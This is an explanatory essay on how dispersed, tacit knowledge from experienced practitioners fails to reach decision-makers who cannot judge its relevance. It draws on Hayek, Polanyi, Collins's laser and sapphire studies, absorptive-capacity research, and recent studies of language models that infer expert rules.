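# How dispersed tacit knowledge reaches decision-makers who cannot judge its relevance

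## The problem: scattered experience, unspoken knowledge and unequal competence

People learn much of what they know about their work by handling many cases, and much of that knowledge is never written down. An experienced nurse, loan officer or machinist can often judge a new case well without being able to fully explain the judgement. The authority to act on what they know usually belongs to someone else, such as a board, a ministry or a court. Economists have written about this difficulty since at least the 1940s, and organisation theorists and philosophers have studied parts of it. Researchers who work on AI oversight now face it too, because a model may have learned from more material than any overseer could read.

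The holder is the person, group or AI system that has the knowledge. The evaluator is the person or body that must decide whether to act on what the holder says. The same person can have both roles at different times. A head nurse may be the evaluator when her staff tell her something and the holder when she speaks to the hospital's director.

The problem arises when three conditions combine. The knowledge is dispersed across many people, places or cases, so no single report contains it. It is also tacit, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's word for knowledge that people show in what they do or judge but cannot fully put into words. Finally, there is a competence gap, which means that the evaluator is less able than the holder to judge this particular matter. The evaluator may still be cleverer, better educated and right about most other things.

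Each of these conditions is usually manageable by itself. A survey can collect knowledge that is merely dispersed. An evaluator who has the same tacit skill can recognise it by watching the holder at work. A competence gap does little harm when the evaluator can easily test the claim. The economist David Henderson, in *Teaching Notes on Hayek, "The Use of Knowledge in Society"* (2024), recalls paying a repairman $69.95 to look at a dishwasher that left streaks on the dishes. After five minutes the man told him to use powder instead of liquid detergent. Henderson lacked the repairman's years of experience, but the advice fitted into one sentence and he could test it on the next load of dishes. Advice is harder to judge when it cannot be stated so briefly and the evaluator has no quick way to test it.

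### Hayek's argument, and what a price carries

The classic account of dispersed knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had claimed in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy efficiently. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that if one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic. But he objected that no mind ever has them all, because they exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the heads of separate people.

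Hayek was concerned with facts about "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows of a machine that stands idle half the day, and another knows of surplus stock that could be used when supply is interrupted. A shipper makes his living from the empty or half-filled journeys of tramp steamers. Hayek thought this knowledge, though not scientific, was as useful to society as knowledge of better techniques.

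Hayek gave two reasons for not sending all this knowledge to a central planner. First, circumstances change daily, and someone has to act before they change again. Second, a central authority works with statistics, and statisticians produce totals by lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars. The decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the planner would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

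That man does not know what is happening elsewhere. Hayek's answer was prices, which he illustrated with tin. If a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply fails, the price rises. Users of tin economise, makers of substitutes find more buyers, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes, although hardly anyone knows what started it. Hayek compared the producers to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

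A price shows how scarce a good has become relative to other goods, but not why. Most users of tin benefit from not having to learn the reason. A company considering building a smelter benefits less, because it would like to know whether the shortage comes from a strike or an exhausted mine. The economist Lynne Kiesling calls prices "knowledge surrogates" because, she argues in *The Knowledge Problem and Institutions*, they communicate the consequences of what many people did but cannot convey the full knowledge behind it.

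In *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, Bowles describes a price as a message about scarcity bundled with a motive to act on it. A trader who thinks tin will run short can buy it with his own money, without first persuading a superior, and his purchase moves the price. The market therefore works without an evaluator, but most of the situations discussed here have one. A nurse's suspicion about a ward routine has no price, so she has to convince somebody.

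Hayek noted the competence gap in passing. He allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but remarked that this merely moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. He assumed for the sake of argument that someone could solve that problem, and went on to the circumstances of time and place. His argument is also more about dispersal than tacitness. The shipper could say which steamer has room, but he would have to tell the right person today. Kiesling separates dispersal from tacitness using the economist Esteban Thomsen's distinction between a "complexity" problem, in which knowledge is scattered over many people, and a "contextual" problem, in which knowledge is tacit, hard to articulate or comes into being only in the course of trading.

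Hayek's "never" is now in dispute. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that machine learning turns local and tacit knowledge into something a head office can store and copy, as in Walmart's central analysis of its shops' sales data. They accept that people on the spot keep an advantage with rare cases and with signals that only someone present can perceive, but expect that advantage to shrink. If they are right, dispersal becomes less of an obstacle, but the competence gap remains, because people at head office still have to decide whether to believe the model's output.

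### Two hundred weak cases

Likelihood ratios can be used to show how much can get lost between a holder and an evaluator, even when both reason correctly. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. Multiplying the odds on the conclusion before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

In this invented example, a nurse folds wound dressings in her own way. With the usual fold, one patient in 21 develops a certain infection. The hypothesis is that her fold prevents the infection entirely. If so, all her patients will avoid it, but 20 in 21 would avoid it even if the hypothesis were false. Each patient without the infection therefore favours the hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of 21/20, or 1.05. The hospital's director has heard many theories about dressings and puts the prior odds of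 this one at 1 to 1,000.

The nurse tells the director about three patients who healed well. Three cases multiply the odds by 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05, which is about 1.16, and the odds move from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 860. The director shrugs, and is right to. But the nurse has seen 200 patients, all of them clean. Two hundred cases multiply the odds by 1.05 to the power of 200, about 17,000, which turns 1 to 1,000 into about 17 to 1. She should be close to 95 per cent sure. (It takes 142 such patients just to reach even odds, so a few more anecdotes would not have helped her.)

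No single case in the 200 is memorable. The statistician I. J. Good, who assisted Alan Turing in wartime codebreaking, explains in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that Turing measured evidence in decibans. The unit is based on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so independent pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying. One deciban is a ratio of about 1.26. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that a person can directly perceive. Each patient's ratio of 1.05 is about 0.2 decibans, well below that threshold. Together, the 200 patients provide about 42 decibans, which outweighs the prior of minus 30.

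The Cultural Cognition Project's *Anyone who doesn't agree must be a Marxist!* objects that Turing had no evidence for the threshold beyond the experience he and his colleagues were accumulating as they worked, which makes it a fair example of the kind of knowledge at issue here. In any case, the codebreakers entered their weights of evidence on tens of thousands of printed sheets and added them up, rather than relying on perception. But no chart records how the nurse folds a dressing, so after 200 patients she has only a strong impression. If 200 different nurses had each treated one patient this way, none of them would have formed even an impression.

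If she recounted all the cases, the director might have less patience than their combined evidence deserves. An article from the Rotman School of Management describes an experiment in which nine arguments persuaded people with little involvement in the issue more than three did. Highly involved people read more carefully, and nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three did. An argument that readers find weak is not quite the same as a true observation with a small likelihood ratio, so the result carries over only loosely. Still, it suggests that a conscientious evaluator may mark down a long list of small points.

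The example assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose instead that the hospital changed its disinfectant in the month when the nurse began to use her fold. The patients might then all have healed cleanly without the fold, and 200 cases would be no better evidence for it than one. Milder dependence also weakens the evidence greatly. If the patients came in 20 batches of ten, and a shared cause settled the outcome for each batch, there would be only 20 independent observations, and they would multiply the odds by about 2.7 instead of 17,000.

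Sinick (2013), in *many weak arguments vs one relatively strong*, defends relying on many weak arguments but notes that they may not be independent. He takes six arguments for the claim that a quantitative degree raises earnings and gives each a 50 per cent chance of being defeated by counterarguments. If the counterarguments succeed independently, the chance that all six arguments fail is about 1.5 per cent. Because they are not fully independent, he puts his confidence in the claim at about 90 per cent. In a comment he adds that when sophisticated people go wrong in this way, one selection effect usually lies behind all the evidence. For example, an investor may like a start-up because the sector is growing, colleagues are keen and impressive people are joining, when all three result from the same bubble. An evaluator who hears "I have seen hundreds of these" usually cannot tell whether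 those cases are independent, and often the person who saw them cannot either.

The illustration also makes the favourable assumption that all 200 cases point the same way. Suppose instead that an outcome occurs in 42 per cent of cases if a conclusion is true and 40 per cent if it is false. Each occurrence still multiplies the odds by 1.05, but each non-occurrence multiplies them by about 0.97, which cancels most of the gain. Multiplying the odds by 17,000 would then take nearly 12,000 cases on average. Few nurses see that many patients of one kind, but the profession as a whole does, and an AI system trained on its records might learn from as many.

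### Where the transfer fails

Suppose now that the nurse is right about the fold. Her knowledge can still fail to reach the director's decision at three different points.

It can fail with her, because she knows that her patients do well but may never have noticed that the fold is the reason, or may be unable to describe what her hands do. Her account will then leave out the part that matters, and even a director with thirty years on the wards would not learn it from what she says.

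Or she does mention the fold, but the director, who is drawing up a plan against infections, takes her remark to be about housekeeping and does not see that it matters. The failure is in the relevance judgement, the evaluator's assessment of whether a piece of knowledge should change the decision. Organisation theorists treat the ability to make this judgement well as part of "absorptive capacity". Hayek complained of something similar when he wrote that people regard practical knowledge of circumstances "with a kind of contempt". This is probably the hardest of these failures to notice afterwards, because nobody turned anything down and the director does not know there was a question to consider.

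In the remaining case, the director understands her claim that the fold prevents infections, and he would change the procedure tomorrow if he knew that were true. But other members of staff have made claims that sounded just as good, about diets and open windows, and he has no ground for believing hers over theirs. John Wentworth argues in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* that even a billionaire willing to pay for a cure for cancer cannot pick out anyone who does know how to produce one from the thousands who wrongly claim to. Disbelief can be sensible here, because if one such claim in a thousand is true, a director who acted on all of them would do a lot of damage.

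The remedy for one failure does not fix another, so it helps to know which one has occurred. A skilled interviewer might get the nurse to describe the fold, but that would not help a director who already understands the claim and cannot tell whether it is true.

Conflict of interest is a separate obstacle that can look similar from outside. *Living with Ignorance*, an essay on experts and the people who depend on them, concentrates on cases where the listener has some reason for scepticism because the expert's economic, professional or personal interests do not fully match the listener's, even if the expert is honest. Such conflicts can arise between people of equal competence. A geologist who buys a mine from another geologist has good reason to doubt the seller's account but is able to judge it. The nurse and the director, on the other hand, both want fewer infections, and the knowledge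 still does not get across. A competence gap does make a conflict of interest more dangerous, because the evaluator cannot catch a slanted account by checking it.

The other is lack of time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this separately from whether knowledge can be transferred. In one version of their model, local managers' information can move freely, but headquarters can process only a limited number of the local businesses in each round, so it forgoes the gains from coordinating the rest. An engineer with 400 unread reports from equally good engineers has the same problem, since she would judge each report correctly if she got to it. More hours would solve it. The director, however, could spend a whole afternoon listening to the nurse and still be no better able to judge what he heard. A year on the ward might help, but by then he would have become a holder of the knowledge himself.

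## Why knowledge from experience resists being put into words

A nurse may know how to fold a dressing but be unable to describe what her hands do. Polanyi thought this was normal for anyone who knows something well. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example was recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but cannot say how they do it. The police can help a witness build a likeness from pictures of noses and mouths, but she still has to recognise the right nose, and she cannot explain how she does that either.

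According to Polanyi, a person relies on many particulars when he attends to the whole they make up, and he cannot list them while his attention is on the whole. A man who feels his way in the dark with a stick at first notices only the handle pressing against his palm. With practice he notices the kerb at the other end, although the pressure on his palm is still his only evidence. If someone asks him what the handle is doing, he has to turn his attention back to his palm, and he loses track of the kerb. Pianists stumble for the same reason when they start to watch their own fingers.

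Even a full list of the particulars might not help a learner. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi explained that a cyclist stays upright at a given angle of tilt by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of his speed, so doubling the speed requires four times the radius. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and memorizing it would not keep a beginner from falling off.

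Polanyi also held that explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, since anyone applying a rule has to understand its words and see that it fits the case. The sociologist of science Harry Collins gives an example from school algebra in *The TEA Set* (1974). A teacher can teach the rule "change side, change sign" in a week. Nobody teaches that an x in chalk means the same as an x in ink, yet a pupil who did not know this could not use the rule.

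### Which kinds could be written down

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins later sorted tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it. He calls it relational when it merely happens to be unsaid. For example, a craftsman guards a trick of his trade, or an expert leaves out a detail because she does not realise that her listener lacks it. The nurse who never noticed her fold is another example. People could write down any piece of this knowledge with some effort, but never all of it at once.

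Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like a cyclist's sense of balance. Scientists can describe it, as Polanyi did, but a cyclist cannot use the description to ride, because he would fall before he had worked out the curve to steer. In *Bicycling on the Moon* (2007), Collins pointed out that a bicycle topples slowly if gravity is weak enough, so a rider might have time to follow written instructions. This kind of knowledge can therefore be written down in principle, but people read and react too slowly to use it.

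Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and Collins knows of no way to write it down. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding one through a city's traffic also requires knowing who gives way to whom and what a driver's glance means, and these conventions differ between cities and change over time. Taber (2013), reviewing the 2010 book, reports Collins's view that individuals are parasites on knowledge located in society. A newcomer picks it up by living among people who have it. Collins thinks science works largely this way, and told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that it has more to do with learning a language or culture than with passing on separate bits of information.

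He also thought that machines could not acquire it. Language models, which learn from what a society has written, now handle many social conventions, so that part of his view looks weaker than it did in 2010. But learning a convention from examples does not put it into words, and the people who built the model may be no better able to state it than before.

### Copying a laser and ringing a crystal

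Collins's evidence comes mostly from physics laboratories, where it is easy to tell whether someone has learned a skill because the apparatus either works or does not. His 1974 study followed the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure when others had reached only about half that pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he calls Origin, announced it in early 1970, two years after first operating it in secret.

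In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. He asked each for the names of others. To find any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked research grant applications and searched for papers citing the original work. He interviewed members of all seven laboratories in depth and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

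Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had hired someone who had worked at one. Even then, many laboratories failed at first and had to visit or call again. Another group built what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

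*Collins*, an online profile of the sociologist, quotes another finding from his book *Changing Order* (1985), that no one succeeded in building the device when the informant was a "middle man" who had not built one himself. This is a problem for any organisation where shop-floor reports pass through several managers.

The written sources failed partly because of secrecy, so their failure does not show that the missing knowledge was impossible to put into words. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. But the laboratories with working lasers often did not know themselves what made them work. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not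 overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

The later study concerned sapphire, a candidate material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million, and nobody in the West could reproduce them. For *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins interviewed the scientists involved and watched the work at Glasgow University.

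In 1998 a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions to get the value he had quoted for it. When they told him they had failed, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. The group went on believing him because they had seen him work. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after a further week they measured a high Q, first in his sapphire and then in an American sample. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

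The experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread, sets it ringing in a vacuum and tries to lose as little energy as possible through the thread. Glasgow had used steel piano wire and fairly long suspensions. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk and very short ones, and he halved the time spent pumping out the air before each trial run so that he could do many more. He greased the silk with lard or by drawing it across the bridge of his nose. Nose grease worked for only some of the Glasgow staff, who entered "Fred-grease" in the laboratory notebook as a variable. Checkhov would also keep adjusting for days when the others would have accepted a result after a morning.

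The Moscow group's book already contained some of this. It had a drawing of a very short suspension, which a reader could easily take as schematic, and it mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. But the book could not convey how much fat to use, and its readers did not know which of its many details to take literally.

Collins concluded that some of what passed from Moscow to Glasgow was detail that had been withheld or omitted, and some was detail whose importance one side had not seen. Some of it, like the right amount of grease, also had to be shown. He found no transfer of the deepest kind of knowledge, such as the ability to form grammatical sentences, because both groups already shared the general language of science. Taber's review, however, gives this sort of laboratory craft as an example of collective knowledge. Collins's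 list fits the relational kind better, since he could write most of the items down after watching Checkhov. Personal contact was not strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported an independent success in July 1999.

Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, questions how well such cases support the general properties that Collins attributes to tacit knowledge. The cases do seem to be weak evidence that any knowledge is impossible in principle to put into words. They are much better evidence that experts unknowingly leave out things that matter, and a reader who depends on the written account misses those things in either case.

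### A cost of transfer, or a limit on what can be said

In a 1994 paper on "sticky information", the economist Eric von Hippel defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra expenditure needed to move it to a given place in a form that a given person can use. This let him avoid the question of what can be put into words. Information can be sticky because it is tacit, because there is a lot of it, or because the recipient lacks related knowledge. The sapphire technique was sticky by this measure, since Glasgow acquired it only after three week-long visits and many months of failed attempts.

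This account and Polanyi's are compatible, because von Hippel counts an apprenticeship as a transfer and Polanyi never denied that apprentices learn. They lead to different advice, though. If the obstacle is cost, an organisation might sensibly pay for an interviewer and a manual. If part of the knowledge cannot be stated, no amount of spending will get it into the manual, and the money should go on letting people work side by side. Von Hippel's definition also makes the cost depend on the recipient. The nurse could probably teach her fold to another nurse in an afternoon, but not to the director.

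The management theorist Ikujiro Nonaka was more hopeful that tacit knowledge could be written down. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), he and Hirotaka Takeuchi argued that organisations create knowledge by converting it between tacit and explicit forms. In socialisation, an apprentice absorbs tacit knowledge by working with a master. In externalisation, people turn tacit knowledge into words, models or specifications. Combination joins pieces of explicit knowledge together, and internalisation turns explicit knowledge back into skill through practice.

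In their best-known case, engineers at Matsushita in 1985 could not get a prototype bread machine to knead dough properly. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She described the motion to the engineers as a "twisting stretch". After a year of trials, which included adding ribs inside the dough case, they had a machine that could reproduce the motion.

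In *Do We Really Understand Tacit Knowledge?* (2003), the organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas argued that Nonaka and Takeuchi misread Polanyi by treating tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has articulated yet. Polanyi held that every act of knowing has a tacit part, the particulars a person relies on while attending to something else, so tacit and explicit knowledge are not separate stocks. A person can turn his attention to one of those particulars and describe it, but he then relies on others that he does not describe. Tsoukas concluded that people can display tacit knowledge in what they do and can talk about it, but cannot convert it into explicit knowledge.

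Tsoukas seems to be right about what Polanyi meant, and the bread machine fits his reading well. The phrase "twisting stretch" draws attention to one feature of what the baker did. It leaves out his feel for when the dough has been kneaded enough, and the engineers needed a year of trial and error after they had the phrase. But their machine did eventually make good bread. Someone deciding whether to act may need only a partial description that works, and how much it leaves out matters more than whether it counts as conversion.

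### Rules inferred from what experts do

Nonaka's route depends on someone noticing the twist. Language models can instead be used to look for regularities in records of expert behaviour, without questioning the experts. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on maths tutoring. They used real exchanges in which a child in the first to fifth grade makes a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors and reduced their accounts to three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy from a list, and identify the intention behind that strategy.

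Cho and colleagues gave the model GPT-4o 320 of these exchanges and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths, gave each person either no guidance or one of several kinds, and asked them to write replies to five mistakes. The results cover 456 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the table shows how far, on average, the novices' replies scored below the experts'.

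| Guidance given to the novices | Shortfall against experts (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Model's steps, written without seeing any exchanges | 0.48 |
| Model's steps from the exchanges, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Model's steps from the exchanges, any number | −0.09 |

Novices with the unrestricted guidance did about half a point better than novices with the experts' own account (0.517, statistically significant). Cho and colleagues take this to support Polanyi. But the advantage disappeared when the model's guidance was limited to three steps, like the interview-based account. Some of the gap may therefore come from the format of the experts' guidance, which offers long lists of strategies and intentions, rather than from any inability of the experts to explain what they know.

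The gain was also in caring, with no significant difference in usefulness. The model's eight steps begin with acknowledging the student's effort and end with encouragement, and about 60 per cent of the replies written with them opened with something like "Good try". When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, those based on general tutoring tips from two university websites scored about as well overall as those based on the steps drawn from the exchanges, but the latter scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher on usefulness.

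The scoring is another weakness. Eight experienced tutors who rated a sample of 40 replies agreed fairly well with GPT-4o on how caring the replies were (a rank correlation of 0.79) but less well on how useful they were (0.54). By GPT-4o's scores, the experts' own replies were barely better than those GPT-4o wrote without guidance, which suggests that the scale misses much of what makes a tutor expert. The study also covers only one subject and one short session. The model did find something that the interview-based account had given little prominence. But any of the four tutors could have said "praise the attempt first", so the result does not bear on whether some knowledge cannot be put into words.

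*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025), a larger study, measured the on-the-job results of 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm, most of them in the Philippines. During 2020 and 2021 the firm gradually introduced an assistant, built on a GPT model, that suggested replies during live chats. Its developers had trained it on past chats labelled by outcome, and had marked which chats came from agents the firm rated as top performers. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average followed 38 per cent of them.

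Because agents got the tool at different times, the economists could compare those who had it with those who did not have it yet. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth did not improve, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not have it.

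One would expect this pattern if the tool were passing the best agents' habits to the rest, and two other findings fit that explanation. When the software broke down, agents who had used it for some months and followed its suggestions closely still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Weaker agents' wording also moved closer to that of stronger agents, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a measure where 1 means identical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the evidence on wording only suggestive, since the topics of the chats may also have changed. The estimates from the breakdowns are noisy.

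Part of the gain probably did not come from tacit knowledge, since the tool also linked agents to the firm's technical documents and improved their English. It helped most with moderately rare problems and with problems that the agent had seldom met. Its training pooled the chats of thousands of people, which gave it an advantage on these problems that no single agent, nor the nurse with her 200 patients, could have. This evidence comes from one firm, and nobody assigned the tool at random except in a small pilot.

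Before the tool arrived, managers at the firm coached agents weekly on a few chats, and often just told them to reduce their handling time rather than suggesting how, such as by asking more questions at the start. Learning with the tool was more like an apprenticeship, because agents tried a phrase and saw how the customer responded. This fits Tsoukas's account of tacit knowledge better than Nonaka's, since the best agents' skill spread without anyone having to put it into words.

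What a model extracts from an expert may not be the expert's own knowledge. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, a paper from a company that builds such systems, concede that many different accounts of an expert's method will fit any finite set of observations. Polanyi's formula accurately describes what the cyclist does, but the cyclist does not use it. To test whether an inferred rule is the expert's own, researchers would need to find cases where rival rules give different answers and see which answer the expert gives. Neither study ran that test. Both measured whether the guidance improved other people's work, which it could do even if the inferred rules were not the ones the expert uses.

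So it is safer to treat the inferred rule as a substitute. The software firm can accept that because it can count the problems its agents solve. A hospital director would be in a weaker position with a rule that a model had inferred from his nurses' records. He could check the rule and teach it, but if an experienced nurse departed from it because something about a patient looked wrong to her, he could not tell from the rule whether she had made a mistake or had seen something that it leaves out.

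## Why evaluators miss what matters

The director would already have to know a good deal about nursing to judge what his nurses tell him, or even to notice that it matters. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) built a theory of firms on this observation in *Absorptive Capacity*. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use, and argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about related subjects.

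They started from the psychology of memory. People store a new idea by linking it to ideas they already have, so someone with few relevant ideas has little to link it to. In one experiment they cite, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned Pascal, partly because they better understood what various programming concepts meant.

A firm can rely on one well-informed employee to follow outside research and explain it to everyone else. Cohen and Levinthal warn that such a "gatekeeper" may not be enough, because colleagues need some background of their own to follow the explanation. Hiring consultants has limits too, because they may know the field but lack knowledge of the firm's routines and problems, much of it tacit. But if the language colleagues share becomes too specialised, they can hardly understand outsiders.

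### How a firm stops noticing

A firm that closes its research group in a fast-moving field finds it harder to interpret early signs that the field is becoming valuable, so it keeps its low opinion of the field and sees no reason to invest again. Even if it hears of an opportunity, catching up is expensive because each stage of learning builds on the one before. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". In the extreme case, the firm never returns to the field, however valuable it becomes.

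Evaluators can miss useful knowledge without being foolish or proud. Managers often complain of a "not invented here" attitude, the rejection of ideas because they come from outside. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that some of this is lockout, in which the ideas are too far from what people in the firm know for any of them to appreciate. The decisions that led to this may each have been reasonable at the time. Hayek attributed the neglect of practical knowledge to contempt, but a well-meaning director could neglect it too.

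The evidence in the 1990 paper is indirect. If firms do research partly to understand other people's research, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is harder to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that firms find basic science harder to use than applied science because it is less targeted to their needs. They combined a survey of research managers with spending figures for 1,719 business units of 318 American firms. Managers rated the relevance of each science on a seven-point scale, and each extra point was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19 per cent of sales for a basic science and lower by about 0.08 per cent for an applied one.

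That pattern fits the theory, but firms that depend on basic science may spend heavily on research for other reasons. Spending is also a poor measure of whether a firm notices what matters, and the figures do not test lockout.

### Copying a practice from the next division

Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, studied transfer more directly by looking at companies that were trying to copy their own best practices from one unit to another. He had often found that one unit performed twice as well as an otherwise comparable one, and sometimes ten times as well, even though copying should be fairly easy when the practice already works and both units have the same owner.

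Eight companies took part, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. They identified 122 transfers of 38 practices, such as software development procedures and having staff appraise their managers. Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit meant to receive it and a third party, and got 271 back. Respondents described how difficult the transfer had been at each stage and answered questions about nine possible barriers. He then calculated the weighted combination of barriers that best tracked the overall difficulty. A larger weight means the barrier contributed more.

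| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity (uncertainty about why the practice works) | 0.34 |
| Distant or laborious relationship between the units | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Unsupportive organisation | 0.10 |
| Source not seen as reliable | 0.09 |
| Practice unproven | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient poor at retaining new practices | −0.25 |

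Managers and researchers had mostly blamed motivation, such as jealousy between divisions or a lack of incentives to share. In these figures, both kinds of motivation together have less than half the weight of absorptive capacity. The negative weight at the bottom is odd, since one would expect a unit that retains practices badly to have more trouble. Szulanski guesses that a unit good at keeping its routines is also slow to give up old ones.

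The ranking of the top three is probably more trustworthy than the exact weights. Only 87 of the questionnaires were complete enough for the main analysis. When Szulanski left out the measure with the most missing answers, he could use 142, and the same three barriers came out on top while the order of the others shifted. The questions also overlap. He measured absorptive capacity partly by asking whether the recipient had the technical competence to absorb the practice, and he measured difficulty partly by asking whether the recipient knew what questions to put to the source. Some of the 0.53 may come from asking nearly the same thing twice. (The difficulty questions also asked whether the source was reluctant to share, though, which should have helped motivation in the same way.)

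A bigger limitation here is that the sample includes only transfers that somebody decided to attempt, and Szulanski says abandoned attempts were hard to find. It leaves out cases where a unit never realised that another division was doing something worth copying. The study therefore mostly concerns what happens after the relevance judgement has gone well, and it may understate the harm done by a lack of related knowledge.

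### Inviting distant ideas and picking familiar ones

An organisation that knows it has blind spots can ask outsiders for suggestions. *Distant search, narrow attention* (Piezunka and Dahlander, 2015) examined how 922 organisations responded to 105,127 such suggestions. The data came from a company that sells software for collecting suggestions, and the organisations included city governments and firms in 14 industries.

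The two researchers measured how far each suggestion was from what the organisation was used to, in its content and in the structural and personal distance of its sender. Each kind of distance separately made the organisation less likely to pay attention to the suggestion. This effect was stronger when many suggestions competed for attention, which they call crowding. So an organisation that invited unfamiliar ideas was still more likely to attend to familiar ones, and this preference grew stronger as more suggestions came in. The organisation theorist Henrich Greve concludes that a distant idea in a crowd has to be truly exceptional to be used.

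Piezunka's explanation, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, is that people with a full inbox deal with the easy messages first. Many organisations also expect staff to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions, and the quickest way to meet that quota is to choose ideas that need little change. He recommends seeking perhaps 100 ideas from very different people rather than 10,000 from anyone. That would give evaluators more time for each idea, but an organisation with no related knowledge might still misjudge them.

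This result concerns which suggestions received attention, not how good they were, so it does not establish that these organisations were throwing away their best ideas. Distant suggestions may be worse on average, because an outsider is more likely to propose something that the organisation tried years ago or that the law forbids. A difference in quality could even explain the effect of crowding. Suppose that the quality of suggestions follows a bell curve and that distant ones are on average half a standard deviation worse. If the organisation accepts everything more than one standard deviation above the average for familiar suggestions, a familiar suggestion is 2.4 times as likely to be accepted as a distant one. If crowding forces the organisation to raise the threshold to two standard deviations, the ratio rises to 3.7, even if it judges every suggestion correctly. To tell whether evaluators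 misjudge distant suggestions or those suggestions are worse, researchers would need to know how good the ignored ones were, which organisations seldom find out.

Park, Piezunka and Dahlander (2024), in *Coevolutionary Lock-in in External Search*, argue that outside contributors treat past selections as a sign of what the organisation wants. Those whose ideas do not fit either stop submitting or adjust what they submit. Over time the organisation receives mainly familiar ideas and could reasonably believe that outsiders have nothing else to offer. This resembles lockout, except that the supply of unfamiliar ideas shrinks as well as the organisation's ability to recognise them.

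### Marking someone else's test

Psychologists have tested whether people who are bad at something can recognise someone who is good at it. The best-known work is Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). In one study, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. Those in the bottom quarter averaged 9.2 correct answers, which put them at about the 10th percentile, but they guessed that they were at the 61st.

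Kruger and Dunning's paper is famous for showing that weak students were overconfident about their own performance. A follow-up four to six weeks later tested how well students could judge other people's work. Kruger and Dunning invited back the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter, and asked each to mark five classmates' tests, which reflected the range of results in the class. The strong students' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students' marks. Over the five tests, the weak students' marks were wrong by 17.4 points in total and the strong students' by 9.2.

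Each student then looked at their own test again and re-estimated how well they had done. The strong students had assumed that their classmates would find the questions about as easy as they did. After seeing their classmates' mistakes, they correctly raised their estimates of their own rank. The weak students had seen better answers than their own but did not lower their estimates, which if anything rose, though not by a statistically significant amount.

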